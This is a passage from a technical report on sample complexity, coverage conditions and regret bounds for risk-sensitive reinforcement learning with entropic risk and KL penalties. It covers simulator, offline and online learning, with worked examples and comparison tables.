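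The ratio of the variance to h² is highest at h = 2/(W + 1). A calculation made for this report shows that, in this case, the next state is either perfect or worthless, its nominal probability of being worthless is 1/(W + 1), and the adversary raises that probability to exactly one half. At β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the nominal probability is about 1 in 22,000. A much more common worthless state would be easier to estimate because the learner would see it often, and a much rarer one would hardly matter because its probability would stay small even after tilting.

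### The hard instances

The MDPs behind the lower bound do have absorbing states, which the agent can never leave. There are two of them. The good one pays 1 at every step, for a value of 1/(1−γ), and the bad one pays nothing. All other states pay nothing and lead directly to one of these two. In the baseline MDP, every action in these states fails, leading to the bad state, with probability 1/W. In a rival MDP, some state-action pair has a failure probability that is lower by

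α = 8εβ / (γ(W − 1)).

At β = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the probability of failure is 4.54 in 100,000 in the baseline and 4.14 in 100,000 in the rival. A risk-neutral agent could ignore this difference, which changes its expected return by less than 0.0001. But the entropic values, about 8.38 and 8.42, are more than 2ε apart, so no single estimate is within ε of both.

The learner therefore has to tell the two failure probabilities apart, which takes on the order of p(1−p)/α² queries, where p is the baseline probability of success. Here that is about 2.8 million queries, of which about 127 would be failures. The learner can't infer anything about one state-action pair from queries to another, so it has to repeat this work for every pair, which explains the factor SA. For policy learning, the construction adds to each state a reference action that is slightly better than the ordinary actions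 but slightly worse than a special action that may or may not be present. A learner that misses the special action learns a policy that isn't ε-optimal.

When states are absorbing, one transition decides the entire future, so the values of the possible next states differ by the full 1/(1−γ). They would differ less if the agent could recover from a bad transition. For value learning, an argument worked out for this report compares the true and estimated Bellman updates at the optimal values. It shows that the 1/(1−γ) in the exponent can be replaced by the difference between the highest and lowest optimal values. Essakine and Vernade obtain a related improvement for episodes, replacing the length of an episode in the exponent with the largest total reward that an episode can yield.

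Extinction is permanent, so the tiger problem also has an absorbing state, but it is much easier than these instances. Suppose that protection is free and that each year with living tigers is worth 1. At β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the optimal value is about 3.02 while the tigers survive and 0 afterwards. The exponential factor is then about 20 instead of 22,026. The yearly extinction risk of 0.06 lowers the value of survival well below 10 and is high enough for a learner to observe extinctions often.

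Mortensen and Talebi also ran MB-RS-QVI on RiverSwim, a standard test problem. Their version is a chain of eight states with a small, easily reached reward at one end and a large reward at the other. With γ = 0.95, they compared β = 0, 1 and 1.25, using between 10 and 100 queries per state-action pair and averaging over 1,000 runs. Reaching a given accuracy took more data at higher β, and even the step from 1 to 1.25 made a large difference. This supports the theory's prediction that the data needed rises with β, but doesn't test the exponential rate. At β = 1, W is 4.9 × 10⁸, so the datasets were far too small for the worst-case guarantee to apply.

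### Other penalties and the limits of learning

The exponential factor comes from the KL divergence and isn't a feature of penalties in general. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, analyze a penalty of λ times the χ² divergence, where λ plays the role of 1/β. With N queries per pair, the error in the estimated values is at most on the order of

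max{ 1/(λ(1−γ)²), λ } / ((1−γ)√N),

which is polynomial in the effective horizon. The reason is that the χ² adversary reweights outcomes much less. Its best response multiplies a probability by at most 1 + 1/(2λ(1−γ)), which is 6 at λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. At β = 1, a KL adversary can multiply a probability by nearly 22,026.

Yang, Wang and colleagues have another reason to prefer a penalty to a constraint. Under their assumptions, the penalty keeps the gradients of the dual problem bounded, whereas with a constraint they can be unbounded. They can therefore learn by stochastic gradient steps without storing an estimate of P, which reduces memory from the order of S²A numbers to SA. However, their bound on the number of samples then grows as 1/ε⁴.

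Some cautious objectives are impossible to learn in this setting. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study objectives that replace the expectation of the next value X with

sup over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] },

where u is a concave, non-decreasing utility function with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero (if u has a kink there, 1 must lie between the slopes on its two sides). Choosing u(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β gives the entropic value, and other choices give the tail average and a mean-variance criterion. They prove that an algorithm with a guarantee for all MDPs of a given size exists exactly when u is finite everywhere.

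The worst-case value corresponds to a u that is zero for gains and minus infinity for losses. A transition of tiny probability can change the worst case completely, and for any number of queries, some MDP has a transition too rare to show up. So although the entropic objective is learnable at every finite β, its limit as β goes to infinity, the sharp infradistribution on the support of P, isn't learnable without further assumptions.

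### What KL balls trade away

One such assumption is a lower limit on how rare a possible transition can be. Let p now be the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. Most bounds for constrained robust MDPs with KL balls depend on 1/p. Earlier bounds had a factor exponential in 1/(1−γ). Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022) removed this factor in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, obtaining a bound of order S²A/(ε²ρ²p²(1−γ)⁴), where ρ is the radius of the ball. They called the belief that robust MDPs are exponentially hard a misconception. They also noted that the exponent in one earlier bound contained the solution of an optimization problem, which had no explicit formula.

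The newest bounds are those of Wang and colleagues. For ρ up to 1, robust value iteration on the estimated model needs, up to constants and logarithms,

SA/((1−γ)³ε²) × ( min{ exp(2ρ/p), 1 + 2√ρ/p, 2/p } + √ρ/(1−γ) )

queries. If ρ is smaller than both p and (1−γ)², this is the same order as for an ordinary MDP. For ρ between 1 and log(1/p), the factor in parentheses becomes 1/p + exp(ρ)/(1−γ). They also prove that for ρ between 1−γ and log(1/p), every algorithm needs at least on the order of

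SA/((1−γ)³ε²) × max{ 1, ρ exp(ρ)/(1−γ), ρ²(1−γ)/p }

queries, so for radii of constant size the dependence on 1/p is unavoidable. For smaller radii the two bounds can be far apart. At γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the upper bound is about 636 times the rate for an ordinary MDP and the lower bound only 1.1 times.

Once ρ reaches log(1/p), the adversary can move all the probability to the worst possible next state. The learner then only has to find out which transitions are possible, not their exact probabilities. Wang and colleagues show that this takes on the order of SA/p queries, whatever the value of ε.

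A calculation made for this report shows why balls are so sensitive to rare events. Suppose the next state is usually worth 10 but has a small probability of being worth 0. The table shows how much this possibility lowers the next state's value, and the β at which the penalty would lead the adversary to make the same choice as it does with the ball.

| Probability of disaster | Loss in ordinary expectation | Loss under the penalty, β = 0.5 | Loss under a ball, ρ = 0.1 | β that matches the ball |
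|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.01 | 0.275 | 0.375 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.119 | 0.94 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000001 | 0.0000003 | 0.068 | 1.57 |

Under the penalty, the disaster has almost no effect once its probability p is well below 1/W. Under the ball, the loss shrinks only in proportion to about 1/log(1/p), because the adversary can use all the KL divergence it is allowed to make the disaster more likely. The matching β rises as the disaster gets rarer. Estimating the value under the ball to within 0.03 requires knowing whether a one-in-a-billion transition is possible. Without a lower limit on p, the number of queries therefore grows roughly as exp(cρ/(ε(1−γ))) for some constant c, which is exponential in 1/ε, while for the penalized problem it grows only as 1/ε².

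Using a ball thus replaces the dependence on exp(β/(1−γ)) with a dependence on 1/p. This helps if the designer knows that every possible transition is fairly common. But a finite sample can't confirm this, because the transitions that make p small may be too rare to appear in it.

A designer who knows a lower limit on p can also use it with the penalty. The following argument is this report's own. Let m be the largest value of exp(−βV) among the possible next states, and let h be its mean. The state where m occurs has probability at least p, so h is at least pm. The variance of exp(−βV) is at most mh, so the variance divided by h² is at most m/h, which is at most 1/p. The proof by Bahrami and colleagues then works with the smaller of W/4 and 1/p, up to constants. At β = 1, γ = 0.95 and p = 0.001, this replaces a factor of about 120 million with one of 1,000. This result doesn't contradict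 the lower bound, because failures in the hard instances have a probability of about 1/W, which makes 1/p about as large as W.

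## What can be learned from a fixed dataset?

With a simulator, the learner can query any state and action. But a hospital or a conservation group may have only records of past decisions, and new experiments may be slow or dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning learns from such records alone.

The dataset is a list of N transitions (s, a, s′). A behaviour policy, which the learner may not know, picked the actions, and the nominal model P produced the next states. The simplest analyses treat the transitions as independent, with each pair (s, a) drawn from a fixed distribution μ and s′ drawn from P(·|s,a). As in the simulator setting, the data give information only about P.

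### Coverage and pessimism

If the behaviour policy never tried the best action, more records from it won't help. Theorems about offline learning therefore assume coverage, which is usually measured by a concentrability coefficient C. This is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time at a pair that makes up 1% of the data, C is at least 10. All-policy concentrability limits this ratio for every policy, while single-policy concentrability limits it only for the optimal one. The second condition is much easier to meet when the records come from people who were good at the task.

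Single-policy coverage leaves some actions with few records, and one of them may look excellent by luck. Pessimism therefore subtracts a penalty from each estimated action value. The penalty is smaller for state-action pairs with more records, so it lowers the optimal policy's estimated value only slightly if the data cover that policy well.

Pessimism and the KL adversary both lower values, but pessimism protects against errors in the estimate of P and shrinks as the dataset grows. The adversary protects against differences between P and the real world, so its effect remains even when the learner knows P exactly.

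The adversary also makes coverage harder. Suppose a tiger population has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disease outbreak each year, and next year's value is 8 without an outbreak and 1 with one. At β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of an outbreak to 0.52. If the learner overestimates the value of the outbreak state by 1, the ordinary expectation rises by 0.001, but the entropic value rises by 0.40. The learner therefore needs to know what to do in an outbreak. However, a thousand yearly records have a 37% chance of containing none.

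### Regression with a logarithm in the way

Zhang and colleagues introduced robust fitted-Z iteration, an early algorithm with a guarantee for this problem. It handles state spaces too large for counting by choosing its estimates from a class F of functions, such as neural networks.

Fitted Q-iteration is the standard method of this kind for ordinary MDPs. It computes a target r + γV(s′) for each record, where V(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value, then fits a function of s and a to the targets by least squares. Least squares estimates the average target for each pair (s, a), which is what the ordinary Bellman equation requires.

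The entropic Bellman equation instead requires the logarithm of an average, −(1/β) log E[exp(−βV(s′))]. A single record contains one value of s′, and applying the formula to it gives −(1/β) log exp(−βV(s′)) = V(s′). The logarithm cancels the exponential, so the regression returns the ordinary expectation. For the risky arm at β = 1, it would return 0.9 instead of 0.841.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by estimating the average inside the logarithm:

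Z(s,a) = E[exp(−βV(s′))].

For the risky arm, taking the logarithm after the regression gives the correct value of 0.841. The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Set Z to 1 everywhere, which amounts to assuming that the future is worth nothing.
2. For each record, compute V(s′) = maxₐ′ [ r(s′,a′) − (γ/β) log Z(s′,a′) ] and use exp(−βV(s′)) as the target.
3. Fit a new Z from F to these targets by least squares.
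4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K fits, then choose the action with the highest r(s,a) − (γ/β) log Z(s,a) in each state.

The guarantee needs three assumptions. Positivity requires every function in F to lie between 1/W and 1, where W = exp(β/(1−γ)) as before. Approximate completeness requires that, for any Z in F, some function in F is within ε_c of the exact update of Z, on average over the data. Coverage requires the data to cover every *robustly admissible* distribution, meaning any distribution over state-action pairs that some policy could produce at some time if an adversary changed the transition probabilities within a KL ball around P.

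Zhang and colleagues set the radius of this ball to β, which seems too small. If the next state is worth 0 with probability 1/(W + 1) and 10 otherwise, then at β = 1 and γ = 0.9 the adversary makes a move with a divergence of about 4.3, which exceeds the radius of 1. A radius of β/(1−γ) is always enough, because the adversary's penalty never exceeds the amount by which it reduces the agent's value.

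With probability at least 1−δ, the expected shortfall of the learned policy from the optimal value is at most

2γ^K/(1−γ)² + (γ/β) W × 2C/(1−γ)² × ( 4√(2 log|F|/N) + 5√(2 log(8/δ)/N) + ε_c ).

The first part is the error from stopping after K fits. With γ = 0.9, 94 fits bring it below 0.01. The second part comes from ε_c, the limited range of functions in F, and more data can't reduce it. At β = 1 it is about 4 million times Cε_c, so F has to contain nearly exact updates. The third part, with the two square roots, is sampling error. Even with C = 1, reducing its first term to 0.1 takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ log|F| records.

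The required number of records grows with (W/β)². This expression is smallest at β = 1−γ, and Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing β on that scale. Its growth as β approaches zero comes from a loose analysis, because the problem approaches ordinary offline learning in that limit. They leave open whether the exponential factor is also an artefact of the proof, but note that results in similar settings suggest it is fundamental. They also ask whether pessimism could reduce the coverage requirement to a single policy.

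### The exponential factor is real

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, answer both questions for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm, ERM-VI-LCB, counts and then plans, like the simulator algorithm, but it subtracts a penalty b(s,a) from each action value and replaces any negative state value with zero. For a pair with n records, the penalty is

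b = min{ 1/(1−γ), (4√2/β) [ √((W + 1/W − 2)ℓ/n) + (W − 1)ℓ/n ] + 4/N },

where ℓ = log(4SAN/((1−γ)δ)). A pair with no records gets the maximum penalty of 1/(1−γ). With high probability, the penalties exceed the estimation errors, so the algorithm's estimated value is a lower bound on the true penalized value of the policy it outputs.

The algorithm computes its values from the same records that it uses to estimate P, but standard concentration inequalities require the values to be independent of those records. For each state s, Bahrami and colleagues' proof therefore uses copies of the estimated MDP in which s is absorbing and has a fixed value. The values in these copies don't depend on the recorded transitions out of s, so the inequalities apply. The fixed values form a fine grid, so one of the copies nearly matches the original estimated MDP.

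Their coverage coefficient compares the data with the optimal policy's visits under the nominal model. Let d\*(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends at a pair, and let d^b(s,a) be the pair's share of the data. The clipped coefficient C\* is the largest value of min{d\*(s,a), 1/S}/d^b(s,a), where the clipping keeps frequently visited pairs from demanding too much data. For small ε, the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy, on average over initial states, with on the order of

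SC\*(W + 1/W − 2) / (d\*_min (1−γ)² β² ε²)

records, up to logarithms. Here d\*_min is the smallest share of time that the optimal policy spends in any state. They also prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of

SC\*(W + 1/W − 2) / ((1−γ) β² ε²)

records in the worst case.

The exponential dependence on β/(1−γ) is therefore unavoidable, and the correct power of W is one. The bound for robust fitted-Z iteration, translated to finite state spaces, contains W² and the square of an all-policy coefficient. At β = 1, γ = 0.9 and d\*_min = 0.01, the newer bound is about 22,000 times smaller even if both coverage coefficients equal 1. It is still a worst-case guarantee and requires a lot of data. With two states, two actions, a million records and δ = 0.05, a state-action pair needs about 570,000 records before its penalty falls below the maximum.

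The hard instances resemble those for simulators. In each of about S/4 decision states, one of two actions is slightly less likely to fail. The optimal policy visits a decision state only at the first step, and only a fraction 2(1−γ)/C\* of the records concern these choices. This explains the extra factor of C\*/(1−γ). As β goes to zero, the lower bound becomes SC\*/((1−γ)³ε²), the optimal rate for ordinary offline learning. Bahrami and colleagues note that the same choice of probabilities fixes the simulator lower bound, which was vacuous for small β.

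The two offline bounds differ by a factor of 1/((1−γ)d\*_min). Since the shares of time sum to one, d\*_min is at most 1/S, so this factor is at least S/(1−γ). The upper bound is also infinite if the optimal policy never visits some state, as in the hard instances, which contain unreachable dummy states.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study a broad family of risk measures, including entropic risk, in episodes of H steps. Their pessimistic algorithm needs single-policy coverage, but the number of recorded episodes it needs has no factor of 1/d\*_min. For recursive entropic risk, that number grows roughly as exp(2βH).

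They also prove a lower bound and obtain an exponential factor from it by inserting the utility (exp(|α|t) − 1)/|α|. This utility is convex, so it describes a risk-seeking agent. For the risk-averse utility (1 − exp(−βt))/β, a calculation made for this report gives a corresponding factor of at most 4/(3β). The evidence that risk-averse offline learning is exponentially hard therefore comes from the discounted lower bound.

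### Large state spaces with linear structure

Tang and colleagues study penalized problems in which every next-state distribution is a mixture of the same few unknown base distributions. For each pair (s,a), the d mixture weights φᵢ(s,a) are known and nonnegative, and they sum to one. The adversary can change the base distributions but not the weights, and its penalty is the weighted average of the base distributions' divergences. This structure rules out some unrealistic changes that an unrestricted adversary could make.

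The restriction changes the objective to an average of entropic values, one for each factor, which is never lower than the entropic value of the whole mixture. For example, suppose a pair puts equal weight on a factor that always leads to a state worth 1 and a factor that always leads to a state worth 0. At β = 1, an unrestricted adversary lowers the value to 0.380 by shifting probability between the two states. The structured adversary can change neither factor, so the value remains 0.5.

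With a KL penalty, β is fixed and the entropic value has a closed form, so the learner doesn't have to optimize over a dual variable at every step of the episode to find the worst case for each factor, as it would with KL balls around the base distributions. R2PVI, the algorithm of Tang and colleagues, estimates the averages of exp(−βV(s′)) for all the factors with a single linear regression per step. It raises any estimate below exp(−βH) to that value so that the logarithm is defined, then takes logarithms and subtracts a pessimism penalty. Earlier guarantees for KL balls in this linear setting also required a positive lower bound on the optimal dual variable, which is hard to check in practice. The penalized version doesn't need this assumption.

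With K recorded episodes, the shortfall of the learned policy is at most

16 d² H exp(βH) √(βH + ξ) / (β √(c†K)),

where ξ is logarithmic and c† measures how well the data cover the optimal policy under all admissible transition probabilities. The number of episodes needed therefore grows as exp(2βH). The corresponding bounds for total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) and for χ² are polynomial in H.

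Tang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for all three divergences. It contains the same coverage term as their upper bounds, so coverage under the adversary's transitions matters for any algorithm. However, the upper bounds multiply this term by a factor that the lower bound lacks. For KL, that factor includes 16d exp(βH)/β, so the gap between the bounds is exponential. Tang and colleagues describe the algorithm as near-optimal up to this factor, which is a weak claim for KL.

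The first simulation of R2PVI has five states, 16 actions and three steps per episode, and uses a dataset of size 100 collected by a policy that acts at random. A non-robust pessimistic algorithm does better than R2PVI when the test environment is close to the nominal one, and worse when the difference is large. Raising β makes R2PVI more robust. Varying β produces about the same range of average rewards as varying the radius in an algorithm for total-variation balls.

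In the second simulation, the agent can exercise an option at any of 20 steps. The price of the underlying asset moves up or down by 2% at each step, with equal probability in the nominal model. The linear assumption doesn't hold here, but with a suitable β, R2PVI is as robust as the algorithm for total-variation balls. It takes about as long to run as the non-robust algorithm and less time than the algorithms for total-variation and KL balls. Both simulations use a much smaller multiplier on the pessimism penalty (1 in the first and 0.1 in the second) than the theorem requires, so the results support the method but don't test its guarantee.

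### What the data have to cover

The following argument, worked out for this report, shows how the adversary enters the coverage condition. Let V̂ be the pessimistic value estimate of ERM-VI-LCB, and write ρ(V) for the entropic value of V(s′) under P. Because ρ is concave,

ρ(V\*) − ρ(V̂) ≤ Σ Q̂(s′) [ V\*(s′) − V̂(s′) ], with Q̂(s′) proportional to P(s′) exp(−βV̂(s′)).

An error at the next state therefore counts in proportion to its tilted probability. Applying this inequality repeatedly along the optimal policy bounds the learned policy's shortfall by about 2/(1−γ) times the average pessimism penalty. The average is over the pairs that the optimal policy visits when Q̂ generates the transitions. In an ordinary MDP, Q̂ equals P, so errors in rarely visited states hardly matter, but under the KL penalty a single step of tilting can make a state up to W times more likely.

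The proof by Bahrami and colleagues bounds the largest error over all states, which introduces the factor 1/d\*_min. Using the tilted average instead replaces C\*/d\*_min with one coefficient, the largest ratio of how often the optimal policy visits a pair under any admissible model to that pair's share of the data. The bound keeps a single factor of W and no longer requires the optimal policy to visit every state. In the outbreak example, the new coefficient is large if outbreaks appear in the data only at their nominal rate. A conservation group could reduce it by adding records from other regions that have had outbreaks, as long as the same transition probabilities apply there.

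*Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024) extends fitted Q-iteration to a general class of divergences. For most of these, the planner must optimize a separate dual variable for every state-action pair. The paper's algorithm, RPQ, replaces these variables with one function g(s,a). In each round it fits g by minimizing a dual loss, then fits the action values by least squares. Its error bound depends on the size of the function classes used for g and the action values, and on how well each class can represent its targets.

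The guarantees in this section require different kinds of coverage:

| Work | Policies the data must cover | Transition probabilities | Growth in data needed for KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All | All admissible | exp(2β/(1−γ)) |
| Panaganti and colleagues | All | All admissible | Depends on an unspecified constant |
| Tang and colleagues | Optimal | All admissible | exp(2βH) |
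| Bahrami and colleagues | Optimal, which must visit every state | Nominal | exp(β/(1−γ)) |

Panaganti and colleagues show that a total-variation penalty doesn't require coverage under changed transitions if there is a fail state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave. Coverage under the nominal model is then enough. A total-variation adversary moves probability from good outcomes to the worst one, without having to make any other outcome more likely. If the worst outcome is a known fail state, the learner needs no data about it. A KL adversary instead raises the odds of every bad outcome relative to better ones, including states where the agent still has decisions to make.

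Panaganti and colleagues weaken the requirement further by letting the learner add its own experience in the nominal environment to the fixed dataset. The original data then have to cover only the optimal robust policy under the nominal model. Their algorithm and guarantee for this hybrid setting again use total variation, so they don't show that the same coverage would be enough with a KL penalty.

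## How much does it cost to learn while acting?

A learner that chooses its own actions can collect data that a fixed dataset lacks. But it can learn about a state only after reaching it, and every episode it plays with a poor policy counts against its performance.

### Regret in the nominal model

The theory mostly concerns episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting. The nominal model P generates every trajectory, and nominal-data regret is the total shortfall over K episodes in the entropic value

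V^π(s) = −(1/β) log E_P[ exp(−βR) ],

where R is the total reward of an episode that starts in s and follows π. Without discounting, the entropic value of the whole return equals the penalized robust value for any deterministic policy, so a bound on this regret applies to both problems.

Regret is calculated from the values of policies, not from the rewards the learner collects. At β = 5, the safe arm has a value of 0.5 and the risky arm 0.449. A learner that always plays the risky arm therefore has a regret of 0.051 per round, even though it collects 0.4 more reward per round on average than a learner with no regret.

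All entropic values lie between 0 and H, so regret can't exceed HK, whatever β is. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to show that the exponential factors in their bounds determine how many episodes a learner needs before a guarantee that grows as √K improves on the trivial bound of HK.

### The exponential Bellman equation

Let Q_h(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s at step h, and write

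U_h(s,a) = exp(−βQ_h(s,a)) and Z_h(s) = exp(−βV_h(s)).

The entropic Bellman equation then becomes

U_h(s,a) = exp(−βr_h(s,a)) × E_P[ Z_{h+1}(s′) ].

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) call this the exponential Bellman equation in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. The reward now multiplies the future term instead of adding to it, and the logarithm is gone, so the learner can estimate the right-hand side with an ordinary average. Robust fitted-Z iteration uses the same change of variables. A higher value means a smaller U, so the best action has the smallest U.

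Their algorithm, RSVI2, replans before every episode. It starts at the last step, works back to the first, and does the following for each state-action pair:

1. For each of the N past visits to the pair at step h, compute exp(−β[r + V_{h+1}(s′)]) with the current estimate of V_{h+1}. Let w be the average of these numbers.
2. Compute the bonus b = c (1 − exp(−β(H−h+1))) √(S log(HSAK/δ)/N), where c is a constant and δ is the allowed failure probability.
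3. Set G = max{ w − b, exp(−β(H−h+1)) }. The second term corresponds to a reward of 1 at every remaining step, and a pair with no visits gets this value.
4. Set V_h(s) to the largest value of −(1/β) log G(s,a) over the actions.

The learner then plays the action with the largest −(1/β) log G in each state and adds the new trajectory to its records. (Fei and colleagues use a negative β for risk aversion. The formulas here follow the convention of a positive β.)

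Subtracting the bonus makes the learner optimistic, because a smaller G means a higher value. Suppose the risky arm has paid off in 90 of 100 trials and the square root in step 2, with c included, equals 0.05. At β = 1, the average w is 0.431 and the bonus is 0.032, so the learner rates the arm at 0.918 instead of 0.841. If an action looks good only because the learner has rarely tried it, playing it produces the data that correct the overestimate.

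With high probability, every optimistic value is at least the true optimal value. The regret of an episode is then at most the amount by which the learner overrates the policy it plays. Fei and colleagues write out the rest of the proof only for a risk-seeking agent. The risk-averse version below was worked out for this report and follows the same steps.

Let Δ_h be the true Z of the current policy minus the learner's optimistic estimate of it, at the state visited at step h. Then

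Δ_h ≤ 2b_h + exp(−βr_h) Δ_{h+1} + noise,

where the noise averages to zero. Since exp(−βr_h) is at most 1, errors don't grow as they pass back to the start of the episode. Up to constants and logarithms, the bonuses over K episodes add up to at most (1 − exp(−βH)) HS√(AK), because they shrink as visits accumulate. The last step converts Δ₁ back into a difference in values, which means dividing by βZ. Since Z can be as small as exp(−βH), this gives

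Regret(K) ≤ ((exp(βH) − 1)/β) × HS√(AK), up to constants and logarithms.

For a risk-averse learner, the whole exponential factor comes from this final division. As with a simulator, the factor arises because the learner needs a small relative error in a quantity that may be tiny.

The algorithm from 2020, RSVI, makes similar estimates, but its analysis tracks errors in V instead of Z. In that form, an error can grow by a factor of exp(βH) at every step, so the bound contains exp(βH²) after H steps. A calculation made for this report shows why this is too pessimistic. For a deterministic policy, multiplying the adversary's one-step tilts along a trajectory gives

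(adversary's probability of the trajectory) / (nominal probability) = exp(β(V − R)),

where V is the policy's entropic value at the start and R is the trajectory's total reward. The intermediate values cancel, so the ratio never exceeds exp(βH). An adversary can use this much leverage in a single step, but it can't do so again at each of the H steps.

Fei and colleagues also credit the improvement to a bonus that decays both within an episode and as the number of visits grows. The decay within an episode is exponential only for a risk-seeking agent. For a risk-averse agent with β = 1 and H = 10, the multiplier 1 − exp(−β(H−h+1)) is still 0.95 with three steps left and drops to 0.63 at the last step.

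### From exp(3βH²) to exp(βH/2)

*Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (Liang and Luo, 2022) obtains the same bound as RSVI2 with a different method. Its learner estimates the whole distribution of the return from each state-action pair, then makes the estimate optimistic by moving a small amount of probability from the lowest returns to the highest possible return. On the risky arm, moving 0.05 of probability from a loss to a win again raises the value from 0.841 to 0.918, so the two kinds of optimism give the same value for this arm.

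Planning with distributions works because mixing two returns with the same third return never reverses their entropic ranking. A policy that is optimal from a later state therefore remains optimal as part of a longer plan. For some other risk measures, such as the tail average of the whole return, the best action can depend on the rewards collected so far. Storing full distributions takes a lot of memory, since the number of possible returns can grow as S^H. Liang and Luo therefore also give versions that run in polynomial time with the same regret bound.

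Hu and Leung (2023), in *A Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bound for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe the remaining gap between upper and lower regret bounds as exponential. Their algorithm improves only the polynomial factors in the worst case, but they also prove a bound that depends on the particular MDP and can be exponentially smaller. They show that this bound depends optimally on the statistic they use to measure a problem's difficulty.

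Essakine and Vernade closed the gap for the worst case in 2026. The next table gives the upper bounds without constants and logarithms. The last column shows the number of episodes at which each formula gives an average regret of 0.1, for two states, two actions, H = 10 and β = 0.5.

| Work | Bound on regret | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP, best possible | H√(HSAK) | 4 × 10⁵ |
| Fei and colleagues, 2020 | ((exp(3βH²) − 1)/β) S√(AK) | 6 × 10¹³³ |
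| Fei and colleagues, 2021; Liang and Luo | ((exp(βH) − 1)/β) HS√(AK) | 7 × 10⁹ |
| Hu and Leung, worst case | ((exp(βH) − 1)/β) H√(SAK) | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Essakine and Vernade, leading term | ((exp(βH) − 1)/(β exp(βH/2))) √(HSAK) | 2 × 10⁶ |

All of these bounds grow as √K, and the newest approaches the ordinary rate as β goes to zero. Essakine and Vernade's bound also has a second term, of order exp(βH)S²AH/β, which barely grows with K. The leading term is smaller than this one until K exceeds roughly exp(βH)S³AH, which is about 24,000 episodes in the example and about 3.5 million if β = 1.

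The lower bounds took longer to settle. Fei and colleagues stated in 2020 that every algorithm has regret of at least order (exp(βH/2) − 1)/β times √(HK), up to logarithms, but Liang and Luo report errors in the proof. They prove a bound with the right dependence on S and A, but its exponent is only βH/6 and it covers only risk-seeking agents. Essakine and Vernade give a lower bound that matches the leading term of their upper bound. A risk-averse agent therefore cannot avoid the factor exp(βH/2) in the worst case.

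A designer can avoid the exponential by choosing β of order 1/H. Liang and Luo consider this a natural scale, because the total reward is at most H while its variance can be of order H². Fei and colleagues had another reason to improve on their first bound, since removing its exponential would have required β of order 1/H², which they say leaves almost no risk sensitivity.

Worst-case bounds can be far too high for easy problems. *Cascaded Gaps* (2022) gives regret bounds that grow only as log K when the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin. It defines this margin to include a mistake's effect on later steps, and in some problems its bounds are exponentially smaller than those that ignore margins.

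Other work changes the objective or the state space. *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures* (2023) covers a wide family of risk measures, including optimized certainty equivalents. Its lower bound grows as √(AK), with a constant factor that depends on the measure. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) treats linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the setting in which Jacobson and Whittle first linked risk sensitivity to robustness. It also obtains regret of order √K, although states and actions are continuous.

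### Knowing when to stop

A conservation group might accept poor results during a trial period if it ends up with a good policy. Its goal is then best-policy identification: playing as few episodes as possible before naming a policy that is ε-optimal with probability at least 1−δ. A low-regret algorithm can do this by picking one of its past policies at random. Under the regret bounds before 2026, the number of episodes this method needs grows as exp(2βH), and the method performs poorly when δ is small.

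Essakine and Vernade designed the algorithm Entropic-BPI for this task. Like RSVI2, it plans optimistically with exponentials. Its bonus depends on the estimated variance of Z at the next state, so it explores less where the possible next states have similar values. It also computes a certificate, an upper bound on how far the true Z of its current policy exceeds the optimal Z. It computes this bound backwards through the episode, at each step combining the local bonus with the estimated average of the certificates at the next states.

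For a risk-averse agent, the algorithm stops as soon as

certificate ≤ (1 − exp(−βε)) × (optimistic estimate of Z at the start).

The policy's shortfall in value is (1/β) log(Z^π/Z\*), so it depends on the relative error in Z. The learner doesn't know the true Z, but the optimistic estimate is a lower bound on it, so using that estimate makes the test safe. For the risky arm with β = 1, ε = 0.05 and an optimistic Z of 0.399, the certificate must fall below 0.019. If Z were a hundred times smaller, the certificate would have to be too.

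Let G_max be the largest total reward that any episode can yield. For small ε, the algorithm stops after at most on the order of

( (exp(βG_max) − 1)² / exp(βG_max) ) × SAH / (exp(βε) − 1)²

episodes, up to logarithms. Essakine and Vernade prove a lower bound of the same form. In the example from the table, with ε = 0.1 and G_max = 10, the formula gives about 2.2 million episodes. The match concerns only rates, however. The constant in the lower bound is 1/1650, while the one in the upper bound is about 10²⁶ before logarithms, so nobody could use the theorem to plan an experiment.

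The hard instances resemble a slot machine with about SAH arms. The agent chooses when to leave a waiting state, which leaf of a tree to visit and which action to take there. It then moves to a good or a bad absorbing state. As in the simulator instances, failure is rare everywhere, and a single combination of time, leaf and action makes it slightly rarer. The extra factor of H compared with the simulator bounds arises because the transition probabilities can differ at every step, so the learner must estimate H models.

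G_max replaces H in the exponent because the difficulty depends on the spread of exp(−βR) across trajectories. The proof shows that the errors of the separate steps combine into

Var(exp(−βR)) / E[exp(−βR)]²,

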